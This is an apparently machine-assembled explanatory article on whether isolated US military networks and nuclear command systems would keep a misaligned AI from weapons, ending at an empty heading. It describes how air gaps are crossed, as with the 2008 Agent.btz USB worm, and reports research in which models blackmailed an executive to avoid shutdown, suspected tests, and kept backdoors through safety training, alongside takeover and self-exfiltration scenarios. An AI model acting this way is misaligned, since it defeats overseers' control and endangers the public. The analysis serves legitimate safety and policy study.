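# Air-gapped and classified military networks as barriers between AI and weapons

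## Classified networks, air gaps and nuclear command systems

The US military uses separate computer networks for information at different levels of secrecy. Routine office work travels on an unclassified network with gateways to the public internet. War plans, intelligence reports and orders to move forces travel on classified networks, which the military keeps separate from the internet so that outsiders cannot read or add to the traffic. Officials and journalists often call these networks "air-gapped", which in computer security means having no wired or wireless connection to less trusted computers or networks.

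The separation was developed to keep out human intruders, especially foreign intelligence services. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could be another intruder. The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and especially AI agents, which are models set up to take a series of actions with software tools. Whether isolation would keep such a system away from weapons depends on how isolated the networks are in practice and what other barriers separate them from weapons.

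### The main American networks

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, relies on three main data networks. The largest is NIPRNet, the Non-secure Internet Protocol Router Network, which carries sensitive but unclassified information. Roughly four million people can log in to it, and they use it for e-mail, logistics and ordinary web browsing. It is hardly isolated from the internet. About 60 percent of its traffic was internet-related, according to *DISN* (Shannon, 2008), a briefing by the head of the data division at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's long-distance networks. NIPRNet then had 17 connections to the internet, at 11 locations.

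SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to Secret, the level for material whose disclosure could seriously damage national security. Around half a million people use it, most of them working for the US military and some for other departments, intelligence agencies and allied governments. Commanders use it to track forces, plan operations and pass on orders. It also has ordinary office functions. *Secret IP*, DISA's description of the service, lists e-mail, web services and file transfer.

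The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret material, whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. It also carries intelligence that needs extra protection because of how the agencies obtained it. The Defense Intelligence Agency controls the network, and perhaps 200,000 people have access.

These user counts are unofficial and some are probably years old, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even so, they are high enough to show that access extends well beyond a handful of trusted operators in a sealed room. In the year before Shannon's briefing, SIPRNet had about 1,800 to 2,000 customer connections. DISA controlled the long-distance backbone, while bases, commands and agencies controlled the local networks that connected to it.

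Many staff need more than one network. They usually have a separate computer for each, with a switch that moves one keyboard and screen between them. A 2006 photograph of the National Security Agency's operations centre shows such a switch, with which the user could change between two unclassified networks, one Secret and one Top Secret by pressing a button.

### What "air-gapped" covers

In the US government's glossary for national security systems, two systems have an air gap between them if they are not physically connected and data crosses "only manually, under human control". AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian dictionary of information security, reproduces the 2015 wording of this definition. In everyday usage, people apply the term more loosely, to at least three different arrangements.

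A standalone machine has no network connection. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes a computer that cannot connect to any other by cable or radio, so a user has to transfer data by carrying it on a USB drive. An attacker has to get a person or an object into the room.

A physically separate network joins many machines over cables and switches that carry no other traffic. A factory's control system or a network inside one building can work this way. The separation protects only the network's outer edge, so code that reaches one machine, by whatever route, may be able to spread to the others over the network's own wiring.

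A cryptographically separated network shares long-distance lines with other traffic and relies on encryption to keep its own data separate. At each site, an encryptor sits between the local network and the shared line. It encrypts each outgoing packet, including its original addresses, and puts the result in a new packet addressed to the encryptor at the destination. That encryptor decrypts and checks the packet, then passes it to its local network. Anyone tapping the line sees unreadable data moving between encryptors. Without the key, they cannot insert a packet that the far end will accept, but they can still cut the line or flood it with traffic. The protection therefore depends on the encryptors, the handling of the keys and the physical security of the sites at either end.

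SIPRNet is a cryptographically separated network, as public sources have indicated for decades. Route Fifty's *New backbone pumps up DISN* (1997) described the Defense Information Systems Network (DISN), the military's worldwide data backbone. Subscribers could reach its trunk lines only through NIPRNet or SIPRNet routers, and both networks' routers connected to the same long-distance lines. In 2008, Shannon reported that both networks were moving to a new DISN core, partly to reduce dependence on leased commercial bandwidth. The NIPRNet transfer was 98 percent complete. SIPRNet lagged, and Shannon said its completion date depended on the delivery of encryption devices. His diagram of the planned architecture shows encryptors around the routers that serve Secret customers.

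There is less official evidence on JWICS. DISA's *Network Services*, a page archived in 2012, describes DISN as a single worldwide network "partitioned by security demands" and lists NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS among its data services. DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* (March 2023) groups them the same way. Neither document explains how JWICS traffic is kept separate on the backbone. The military protects JWICS with the same family of encryptors as SIPRNet, so JWICS traffic probably travels encrypted over shared lines, though this does not prove that every link works that way.

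Inside a building, classified computers commonly have their own cabling and sit in controlled rooms, so the network looks almost physically separate. But the line joins a shared backbone once it leaves the base. Some of the argument over whether SIPRNet is "really" air-gapped comes from people looking at different parts of the network.

SIPRNet is not air-gapped by the government's own definition, partly because it uses shared lines. The definition also requires that data cross only by hand, whereas SIPRNet exchanges data with other networks automatically through approved gateways. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, wrote that SIPRNet and JWICS have "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. That seems fair, provided it is understood to mean that some connections exist. "Isolated" is therefore a safer description of both networks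 than "air-gapped".

Unapproved connections also matter. Under DISA's rules, only a part of the Pentagon can request a connection to DISN, for itself or for a partner. The network on the other end needs a security authorisation first, and if a connection breaks the rules, DISA reports it for disconnection. Shannon's briefing gives some idea of the work involved in enforcing such rules. It describes a tool for mapping the unclassified and Secret networks worldwide, which must detect unknown devices, wireless access points and every way in or out. This requirement suggests that the Pentagon was not confident it already knew all the ways in.

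### How data enters and leaves an isolated network

Every isolated military network has legitimate routes across its boundary, because it would soon be useless if it took in nothing new. Analysts need satellite images and news reports, planners need weather forecasts, and software needs patches.

The most formal of these is a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classification. DISA's guide describes these products as controlled interfaces that work manually or automatically and can handle file transfer, web services and e-mail. Each needs its own authorisation, separate from the procedure for ordinary systems. They rely mainly on two mechanisms, which many installations combine.

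A one-way device, or data diode, physically restricts data to one direction. In the common design, a fibre-optic cable connects the two networks, with a light source at the sending end and a light detector at the receiving end. The receiving end has no light source, so no software running there can send anything back through the device. Ordinary network transfers do not work across it because they require the receiver to confirm each batch of data and request whatever went missing. A computer on the sending side therefore sends the confirmations to the original source itself and streams the data across with extra information for repairing errors. A computer on the receiving side checks the stream, rebuilds the file and delivers it.

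A data diode pointing inwards, from a less secret network to a more secret one, lets reports in and prevents secrets from leaving, but it lets harmful files in as readily as harmless ones. A diode pointing outwards lets a sensitive system publish its readings while blocking commands from outside.

A content-checking guard filters messages by their content and format rather than their direction. It ends the incoming connection itself, so no continuous link runs between the two networks. It then takes the message apart and compares each piece with a list of what the rules permit, checking that the file type is approved, that every field holds the right kind of value, and that the classification label allows release to the other side. The guard may also scan for known malicious code and forbidden words. Many guards then build a new copy of the file from only the approved parts, which leaves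 behind any hidden programs or formatting. They send the copy on, keep a record, and reject or hold whatever fails. A human reviewer often has to approve releases from a more secret network to a less secret one as well.

Guards work best with rigid formats. A position report with a latitude, a longitude and a time leaves little room for harmful content. A long document with pictures and tables is much harder to check, and a guard has no rule against a well-formed sentence that is false or misleading. This limit matters more when the recipient is an AI model that may act on what it reads.

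Other routes depend on people and supply chains. Even the strict definition of an air gap allows removable media, such as USB drives and discs carried by hand. A computer worm spread by this route through the Pentagon's networks in 2008, including classified systems. Software updates start on commercial suppliers' connected networks and reach isolated machines through a cross-domain solution or on a disc, so whoever installs an update is trusting both the supplier and its security.

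New hardware raises the same problem, and the military cannot avoid buying it. Shannon reported that more than 250 routers of a single Cisco series were in use across DISN in 2008, when Cisco was about to stop maintaining their software. This put the security authorisations of both NIPRNet and SIPRNet at risk. Known flaws in old equipment go unrepaired if the military keeps it, so it has to bring in new devices that other people designed, built and shipped.

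Users and administrators, including contractors, can also carry information across the boundary. They read, type, copy and make mistakes, and boundary devices do not inspect what cleared people remember.

An intruder that gets into an isolated network may also need a return path, a route by which code inside can send data out or receive new orders. Spying nearly always needs one, because stolen documents have to reach the thief. Sabotage may not, if the code arrives with its instructions. A data diode that only lets data in may therefore do much to prevent espionage but little to stop a program that needs no further contact with its maker. If the intruder is a misaligned AI, it also matters whether the AI itself has crossed the boundary or only some code it wrote, since simple code without a return path cannot query the model that produced it.

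### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear weapons depend on more than any one of these networks. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3. Situation monitoring collects and assesses information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning prepares options for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the review and consultation before an order. Force direction covers carrying out the order, stopping it, and preventing unauthorised use. Force management keeps crews and weapons trained, deployed and maintained.

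NC3 was built in stages over decades, with no single designer. In the 1950s, the United States and Canada built the first parts, a line of 57 radar stations across the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that those radars could not detect, so the Air Force added a separate set of missile-warning radars, complete by 1961, and put warning satellites into orbit in the 1970s. The last major upgrade came in the 1980s. Each addition was designed for the threat at the time, often within a different branch of the armed forces, and most of the older parts stayed in service. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components today, including radars, satellites, fixed and airborne command posts, radios and undersea cables. Some links are highly classified, others are simple phone lines, and part of the system runs on commercial infrastructure.

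This patchwork of old, dissimilar equipment has no common point of entry, and an intruder who had mastered one component might have learned nothing useful about the next. But a system with so many parts and owners is also hard for its defenders to survey. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is at least as concerned about the very large number of non-nuclear networks, sensors and platforms that feed into the nuclear enterprise, or could. He also distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from NC3, the means of exercising that authority. By that distinction, an intruder might damage NC3 by corrupting a sensor or silencing a radio link without acquiring any authority to launch.

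Access to SIPRNet or JWICS does not give an AI access to NC3, but an AI kept out of NC3 itself could still influence the people who use it. For example, a false report on an ordinary intelligence network could reach a nuclear decision-maker through a briefing.

### An AI outside and an AI inside

So far the AI has been outside the boundary, as a foreign spy would be. The military's use of commercial cloud computing could also put it inside. The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level (IL) based on the information it may hold. IL2 covers information suitable for public release, IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, with tighter requirements at IL5, and IL6 covers Secret data. The Pentagon's 2026 announcements about AI also use IL7 for more highly classified systems, though the label is not yet settled. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*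 (Edwards, 2026) reports agreements to place frontier models in both IL6 and IL7 environments, but it also reports that the software company Oracle lists its services at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and names Top Secret environments separately. Knowing a system's Impact Level shows how secret its data is but doesn't show what an AI model there has permission to do.

An AI trying to enter a classified network from outside therefore needs separate treatment from one that the network's owners install themselves. An AI running on outside computers that tries to get itself or its code into the network faces all the defences described above: the encryptors, the guards, the diodes and the checks on drives, suppliers and staff. If an AI installed by the owners is misaligned, the boundary can at most limit what it sends out and what it receives from outside. Protection then depends on the permissions the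 AI holds inside the network and on whether anyone notices when it misuses them.

Being on a network, acting on it and firing a weapon are separate steps. An AI on a network may only occupy one computer or answer questions typed into one program. To read other people's files, change a targeting database or send a message as an officer, it needs accounts and permissions that the first computer may not provide, or security flaws that let it bypass them. For example, a model deployed to summarise reports on a Secret cloud may have no tool for changing files there. Firing a weapon usually requires things that no general-purpose network supplies, such as a crew, a loaded launcher and a valid order. Some nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming without a code held by higher authority.

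## Three views on whether isolation keeps AI from weapons

Writers on AI and war disagree about how well these barriers would hold against a capable misaligned AI. Some think that isolation and the simple construction of nuclear weapons will together keep it out. Others expect isolation to slow it but not stop it. Still others doubt that the barriers will matter much, because armed forces are installing AI inside the isolated networks.

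Few proponents of these views directly address whether isolation keeps AI from weapons. The most detailed arguments about nuclear networks concern whether one country could use AI to disarm another, and writers on rogue AI often give military networks only a sentence or two. These arguments need some adjusting to apply to a misaligned AI, which sometimes changes their conclusions.

### Isolation as a lasting barrier

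The case for isolation begins with how the weapons are built and deployed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask what would happen if a country used artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, against a rival's nuclear arsenal. They are unsure it would succeed, partly because nuclear arsenals are so unsophisticated. The first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment. A bomb needs only conventional explosives that force fissile material together hard enough to start a chain reaction. Long-range missiles do use microprocessors for guidance, but 1950s technology would suffice. The United States also divides its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and the submarines can hide under hundreds of feet of water indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib write that these weapons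 "are not networked" and "cannot be directly hacked."

Goldstein and Salib then concede that an AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. This is a large concession, because the main worry was always about the people and equipment that tell a crew what to do, which depend on networks of some kind, rather than about an AI sending commands straight to a warhead. They leave the point open. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate what it could do, but the next most common is to imagine "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike, AIs" that can overcome any difficulty.

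Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, have examined the command systems more closely. Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, interviewed them for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Both think deterrence will probably survive AI, and their main reason relating to command networks is redundancy. Lalwani says American NC3 has more than 150 systems, fewer than Cortino and Murphy's count of components, presumably because Cortino and Murphy divided the network more finely. Nuclear powers bury some command bunkers about 700 metres down and keep other command posts in the air. They also run duplicate links on different frequencies and, where they use digital technology at all, with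 different software.

Winter-Levy names three obstacles to attacking these systems through cyberspace. First, governments spend enormous sums defending them, so they are probably among a country's best-protected networks. Second, an attacker would probably need persistent access, which risks discovery and retaliation. Third, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real target, because the attempt might look like the opening of a nuclear attack. It has to practise on a model of the network, which can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system.

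These obstacles would also hinder a misaligned AI, though not equally. Fear of retaliation may not restrain an AI that has no cities to protect. Discovery would still be a setback, since its operators could shut it down or cut its access. The rehearsal problem looks the hardest of the three to overcome, because an AI that is good at writing code would still lack facts about a secret system.

The rest of the argument applies less well to AI. To disarm a rival, a country has to find or silence practically all of the rival's nuclear forces at once, since a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An AI trying to cause a nuclear explosion, or merely a war, would need far less, perhaps one order that a crew obeyed or one false warning that a leader believed. Redundancy that protects a command system from being silenced doesn't obviously protect its users from being deceived.

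Some of the backups could make deception more dangerous. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. It may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack appeared to have destroyed the national leadership. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite both as reasons why an enemy could not escape retaliation by wrecking the command system. But neither protects against a false belief that the country or its leadership has been destroyed.

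Goldstein and Salib see a related danger in how governments might respond to AGI. A government that feared for its arsenal might try to make it harder to disarm by letting more people order a launch, or by rigging its missiles to fire unless someone cancelled the sequence at regular intervals. They expect such measures to substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

Winter-Levy calls cyber operations the biggest uncertainty in assessing command systems, and accepts that vulnerabilities "almost certainly exist". Pimpale (2026) does not share his confidence about deterrence, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could upset it.

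A 2025 study of extinction risk by RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). This finding is limited to extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, says he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

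The analysis of nuclear war assumed that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess. It concluded that the blast, fallout and nuclear winter would still most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and dispersed. Even explosions over the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The result would be the same if every launch system were on the public internet, so it is not evidence that isolation works.

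The RAND study is much less reassuring about whether an AI could bring about a launch, and describes three ways it might happen. A government might deliberately build AI into its nuclear decision-making. An AI might deceive the people with authority over the weapons, either with political messages that persuade them a strike is necessary or with falsified technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control in a future where nuclear safeguards are weak, most likely through a computer network. A network boundary directly obstructs only unauthorised control, and does much less against deception.

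The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, published a reply the following month, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group pointed out that RAND's full report treated both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and discounted them as extinction threats only because one nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The group also thought RAND had set the wrong test, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and with no deadline.

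A reader commenting on the reply defended RAND, saying the researchers had deliberately considered only methods that might kill everyone and were not trying to offer comfort about nuclear war. That is a fair defence of the study, but the Observatory's test is closer to the right one for judging isolation, because isolation has failed if an AI fires even one missile, however many people survive. The Rotterdam figure is less persuasive because it is one favourable case, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. An AI would need some comparable means of enforcing its terms.

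RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater have since made a more direct case for safeguards. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* argues that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, "will still operate within the constraints of computation, information theory, and physics". If so, intelligence alone cannot send a signal where no channel exists. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critical response on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists air gaps, metal enclosures that block radio signals, limits on bandwidth, and cryptography among the safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider promising. The two researchers also suggest requiring several people to act together to bypass a control, since persuasion does not always work.

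The protection from having several guardians depends at least as much on how differently they check a request as on how many of them there are. If an AI had a one-in-ten chance of fooling any one guardian, and three guardians judged independently, it would fool all three only once in a thousand attempts. But colleagues often share the same training, superiors and sources of information. If one forged message would convince any of them for the same reason, the chance of fooling all three could stay close to one in ten.

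### Isolation as a delay

The critic in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* finds a precedent or a weakness for each of RAND's safeguards. Air gaps were "already broken by Stuxnet", the worm that damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant. Someone could manipulate people into undoing a radio-proof enclosure or giving up a cryptographic key, and an AI might need very little bandwidth. The critic argues that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards and a superintelligence would be at least as capable, so nobody should expect the safeguards to hold against it by default.

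The argument correctly shows that an air gap does not guarantee protection, but it does not show how often air gaps fail or what else an intelligent attacker needs. States that attack isolated networks can use spies, laboratories and copies of the target's equipment. An AI might have to obtain each of these through people who could refuse or report it.

For this reason, much of the case for expecting only a delay depends on people. More than a decade ago Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about misaligned AI, ran a role-playing exercise in which he played a superintelligence confined to a box and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let him out. He often succeeded. The forum critic thinks the exercise helped convince early AI safety researchers that confinement was a dead end, but also notes that the gatekeeper sometimes won. A game is weak evidence about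 cleared staff who follow written procedures and face prison for breaking them, but it does suggest that some people would give in and that a determined person can refuse.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a US nuclear security organisation, also emphasises people. It warns that AI, large stores of data and networks are creating new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, particularly through attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security. Isolating a network does little to prevent such attacks. An officer may work all day on a network with no internet link, but an outsider who wants to study, bribe or threaten the officer can still reach their phone, bank account and family.

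The people who trust deterrence most also accept that technical weaknesses exist. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani urged governments to review their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace, and recommended a book by Herb Lin on cyber vulnerabilities in the nuclear system. So the dispute is largely about how long the weaknesses would stay out of an AI's reach, and whether defenders would use that time to fix them.

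Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into practical advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes faster than they can adapt, a dangerous period follows. Some advances would also be hard for other countries to see. A country that covered the ocean with sensors would visibly warn its rivals, but one that only got better at analysing its existing intelligence might give no warning. An AI's improvement at breaking into networks would probably be hidden too, at least until someone tested the model or it attacked something.

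A delay of several years could be nearly as good as a lasting barrier if defenders used it to find flaws and replace weak equipment. The forum critic doubts they would have that long. RAND's approach requires people to re-examine security thoroughly and repeatedly, which may take years. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from ordinary to superhuman ability within weeks or months, would leave no time for this. Responding to a similar point about states, Winter-Levy argues that governments are also slow to change their procedures and trust new technology, so a sudden technical breakthrough would not lead to a sudden attack. That argument is much weaker when the attacker is a misaligned AI, which would not have to wait for a government to adopt it.

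Takeover scenarios tend to say little about how an AI would cross an air gap. In the forum critic's simplest scenario, an AI kills 1 percent of the world's population as a demonstration and frightens the rest into submission. The possible means include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacked cars, poisoned food and water, and conventional weapons that "may be connected to the internet, or may have bypassable air gaps". The critic doesn't explain how the AI would bypass the gaps, so it is hard to tell whether the scenario requires a modest improvement on known attacks or something nobody has ever done. One commenter on the Observatory's earlier reply to RAND had asked for this kind of concrete example. But publishing a workable plan would be irresponsible, so the lack of detail is only weak evidence for or against the scenario.

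The length of that list also weakens the link between takeover and classified networks, because an AI with so many ways to hurt people has little reason to begin with the best-guarded one. In a takeover scenario from RAND, the AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Such an AI might never need a military network, in which case good isolation would protect the weapons without preventing the takeover.

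### AI on the inside

Isolating a network does not keep out an AI that its owners install, and the US military has begun to use frontier models in its targeting work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders find and choose targets. The system sped up targeting in the war with Iran, during which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven has been in development since 2017 and has mostly relied on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that picks out objects in images, but it has recently added frontier models. The strike count indicates how heavily the system was used, but not how much any model contributed to choosing targets. The same analysis casts doubt on whether the US military can soon build AI into physical machines that act on their own.

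*Off Target* (Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, 2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains why models are likely to gain more access. Organisations usually restrict what an AI can see and do. A model that analyses intelligence gets limited data, one that helps with planning cannot carry out the plan, and one that assists cyber operations works in a closed environment under human supervision. These limits made little difference to models' usefulness while models were too weak to do much with wider access, but the difference grows as models improve. An intelligence model would be more useful with more data, a planning model with a link to command systems, and a cyber model with direct access to the internet.

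Official policy adds to the pressure. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the CNAS paper quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon knew about the risk of misalignment and decided to accept some of it.

This would matter less if tests could reliably detect a misaligned model before anyone installed it, but Withers, Kim and Chiu give several reasons to doubt that they can. One is that a model may pursue the wrong goal and still behave well in testing, because that goal and the intended one call for the same actions there. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right anyway. Similarly, a military model might learn to win engagements but give no weight to the danger of escalation,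 because its training exercises never made it consider that danger.

Models can also detect when they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved more often. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour on a real network than it appears.

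Retraining may not fix a faulty model either. Anthropic researchers trained models they called sleeper agents to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that a customer could receive a model with a serious hidden fault, run the usual checks and find nothing wrong. It does not show that such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers planted it on purpose.

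Another Anthropic experiment, from June 2025, more closely resembles an AI working inside an organisation. The researchers put models in a simulated company where they could read employees' e-mails and send their own. Leading models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the set-up unrealistic. Withers, Kim and Chiu accept some of that criticism, and wrote in March 2026 that models had so far behaved worse in experiments than in real use. But the models' access to e-mail was ordinary. An assistant on a classified network would plausibly also need to read and write messages, which could concern military operations.

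The authors also suspect that misalignment could be more likely in military work. War produces situations unlike anything in training, and adversaries deliberately create more of them. Developers generally train models to be honest and harmless, but a military user may need a model to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or help apply force. Teaching a model to do these things only with proper authority is harder than teaching it never to do them.

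Isolation can still be useful. The same authors worry about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers where its operators can no longer control it. Its ability to do so depends partly on its connection to the internet and to other systems that could hold the copy, so an isolated network may be a good place to confine an installed AI. Their recommendations include running exercises in which testers assume that the model is working against its operators, and buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's.

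*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, takes this argument to its extreme. In its darker ending, governments give a misaligned AI an ever larger role in their economies and armed forces because it serves them well and they fear falling behind. The AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story shows how an AI could gain military power without breaking into anything, but it is not evidence that governments would behave this way.

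AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because enemies would try to fool the system and it would have very little data on nuclear war to learn from. The article argues that the greater danger comes from arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines, any of which could push human leaders towards war.

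However, keeping a person in charge may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because nuclear-armed states have not agreed on how to define or enforce it. The Irregular Warfare Center describes three competing powers rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure without agreeing on what meaningful human control requires in practice. Neither source claims that an AI can now launch a weapon.

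With conventional weapons, AI is already closer to the decision. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. An officer may approve every strike and still be choosing from a list that an AI drew up. The strongest argument about AI inside military networks therefore requires only that the people with authority to fire rely on its output.

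### Four questions that divide the views

**Can code enter an isolated network and do its work unaided?** The main evidence is the history of past breaches. If code has repeatedly crossed air gaps and done damage without a channel back to its makers, defenders of isolation would have to rely more on the safeguards between the network and the weapon. If successful attacks usually depended on insiders, couriers or regular contact with their makers, people who expect isolation to cause only a short delay should expect a longer one. Neither result would matter much to people whose concern is an AI that the military itself installs.

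**Could an AI mount such an operation?** Besides writing the code, the attacker has to learn how a secret system is built, get something or someone across the boundary, and succeed without a full rehearsal. Evidence that an AI could do all this against well-defended and unfamiliar networks would undercut the best argument for isolation, Winter-Levy's point about knowledge and testing. Evidence that AI still needs skilled people for the hardest steps would support the view that isolation holds, at least for now. AI may also help defenders, and if it helps them more than attackers, the delay that isolation provides may not shrink even as attackers improve.

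**Does access to a network give control of a weapon?** If crews, codes and physical locks would stop an intruder who controlled all of SIPRNet from using a weapon, people who fear hacked weapons would have to limit their claim to theft, disruption and deception. People who worry about installed AI would have to show how its bad advice could get past the same checks. But if a forged order or false warning could get an attack through those checks, defenders of isolation could no longer rely on warheads having no network connection. The answer may well differ between nuclear and conventional weapons, because a corrupted target list might be enough to direct a conventional attack.

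**How far are armed forces giving up isolation?** A model that can only summarise documents on a sealed network poses a limited danger. If most military AI stayed like that, people who think isolation no longer matters should reconsider. If commanders give AI agents wide permissions and connect them to planning, targeting and command systems, defenders of isolation would be relying on a barrier that the armed forces themselves were removing. This would also matter to people who fear an attack from outside, because each new connection is a possible way in for an intruder.

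## The 2008 Agent.btz infection and other breaches of US classified networks

The best-known intrusion into American classified networks began with a USB drive. In 2008 Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), spread through both the unclassified and the classified networks of the US military. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, later called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. People who dealt with the worm still disagree about who sent it, and nobody has shown publicly that it accomplished anything once it was there.

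Before the 2008 infection, intruders had been taking files from internet-connected government networks for at least ten years. Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* quotes an FBI official who told Congress in 1999 that intruders had taken large amounts of "unclassified but sensitive information" from government systems. But before the worm, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", Lynn told an audience in New York in September 2010, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of *Foreign Affairs LIVE*.

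### How the worm entered and crossed over

*Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), an article in Foreign Affairs, gave the first official account of the infection. Someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code loaded itself onto a network belonging to Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and spread unnoticed on both unclassified and classified systems. In his New York talk, Lynn said the code reached the classified systems when someone used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one.

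Shachtman identifies Agent.btz as a variant of SillyFDC, a worm then about three years old that copied itself from removable drives to computers and from those computers to other removable drives. One way to stop it was to switch off autorun, a Windows feature that started any program on a drive as soon as a user plugged it in.

People could therefore carry the worm between networks just by doing their ordinary work. Suppose a staff officer copies a map from an infected unclassified computer onto a drive, and the worm copies itself onto the drive too. When the officer plugs the drive into a classified computer, Windows starts the worm, and that computer then infects other drives attached to it. The worm never passes through the encryptors and guards on the network's cables, and it can cross even a strict air gap.

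Some accounts say that a spy left infected drives in a car park for American personnel to pick up. C4ISRNET's *What the future holds for Cyber Command* (2019) presents this as fact and describes several drives in several car parks overseas. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worm that Wreaked Havoc for US Military* describes one drive in one car park, at a base in the Middle East, and adds the word "supposedly". Lynn's account of how the infection began doesn't mention a car park. MeriTalk's *Four Horsemen Reflect on Creation of CYBERCOM* reports public remarks by Paul Nakasone, who later ran both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command. Its account begins with an infected flash drive that the department discovered in Afghanistan, which could mean that a soldier found it lying on the ground or that investigators recovered it from a computer there.

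No primary source in the public record supports the car-park story, so it is best treated as disputed. Lynn's account is compatible with either a planted drive or a worm that was already common on drives in the region. The difference has some bearing on AI, because an AI would have to recruit or deceive someone on the spot to plant a drive outside a base, while a worm already common in the region would not have needed anyone to plant it.

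### Discovery, the drive ban and the clean-up

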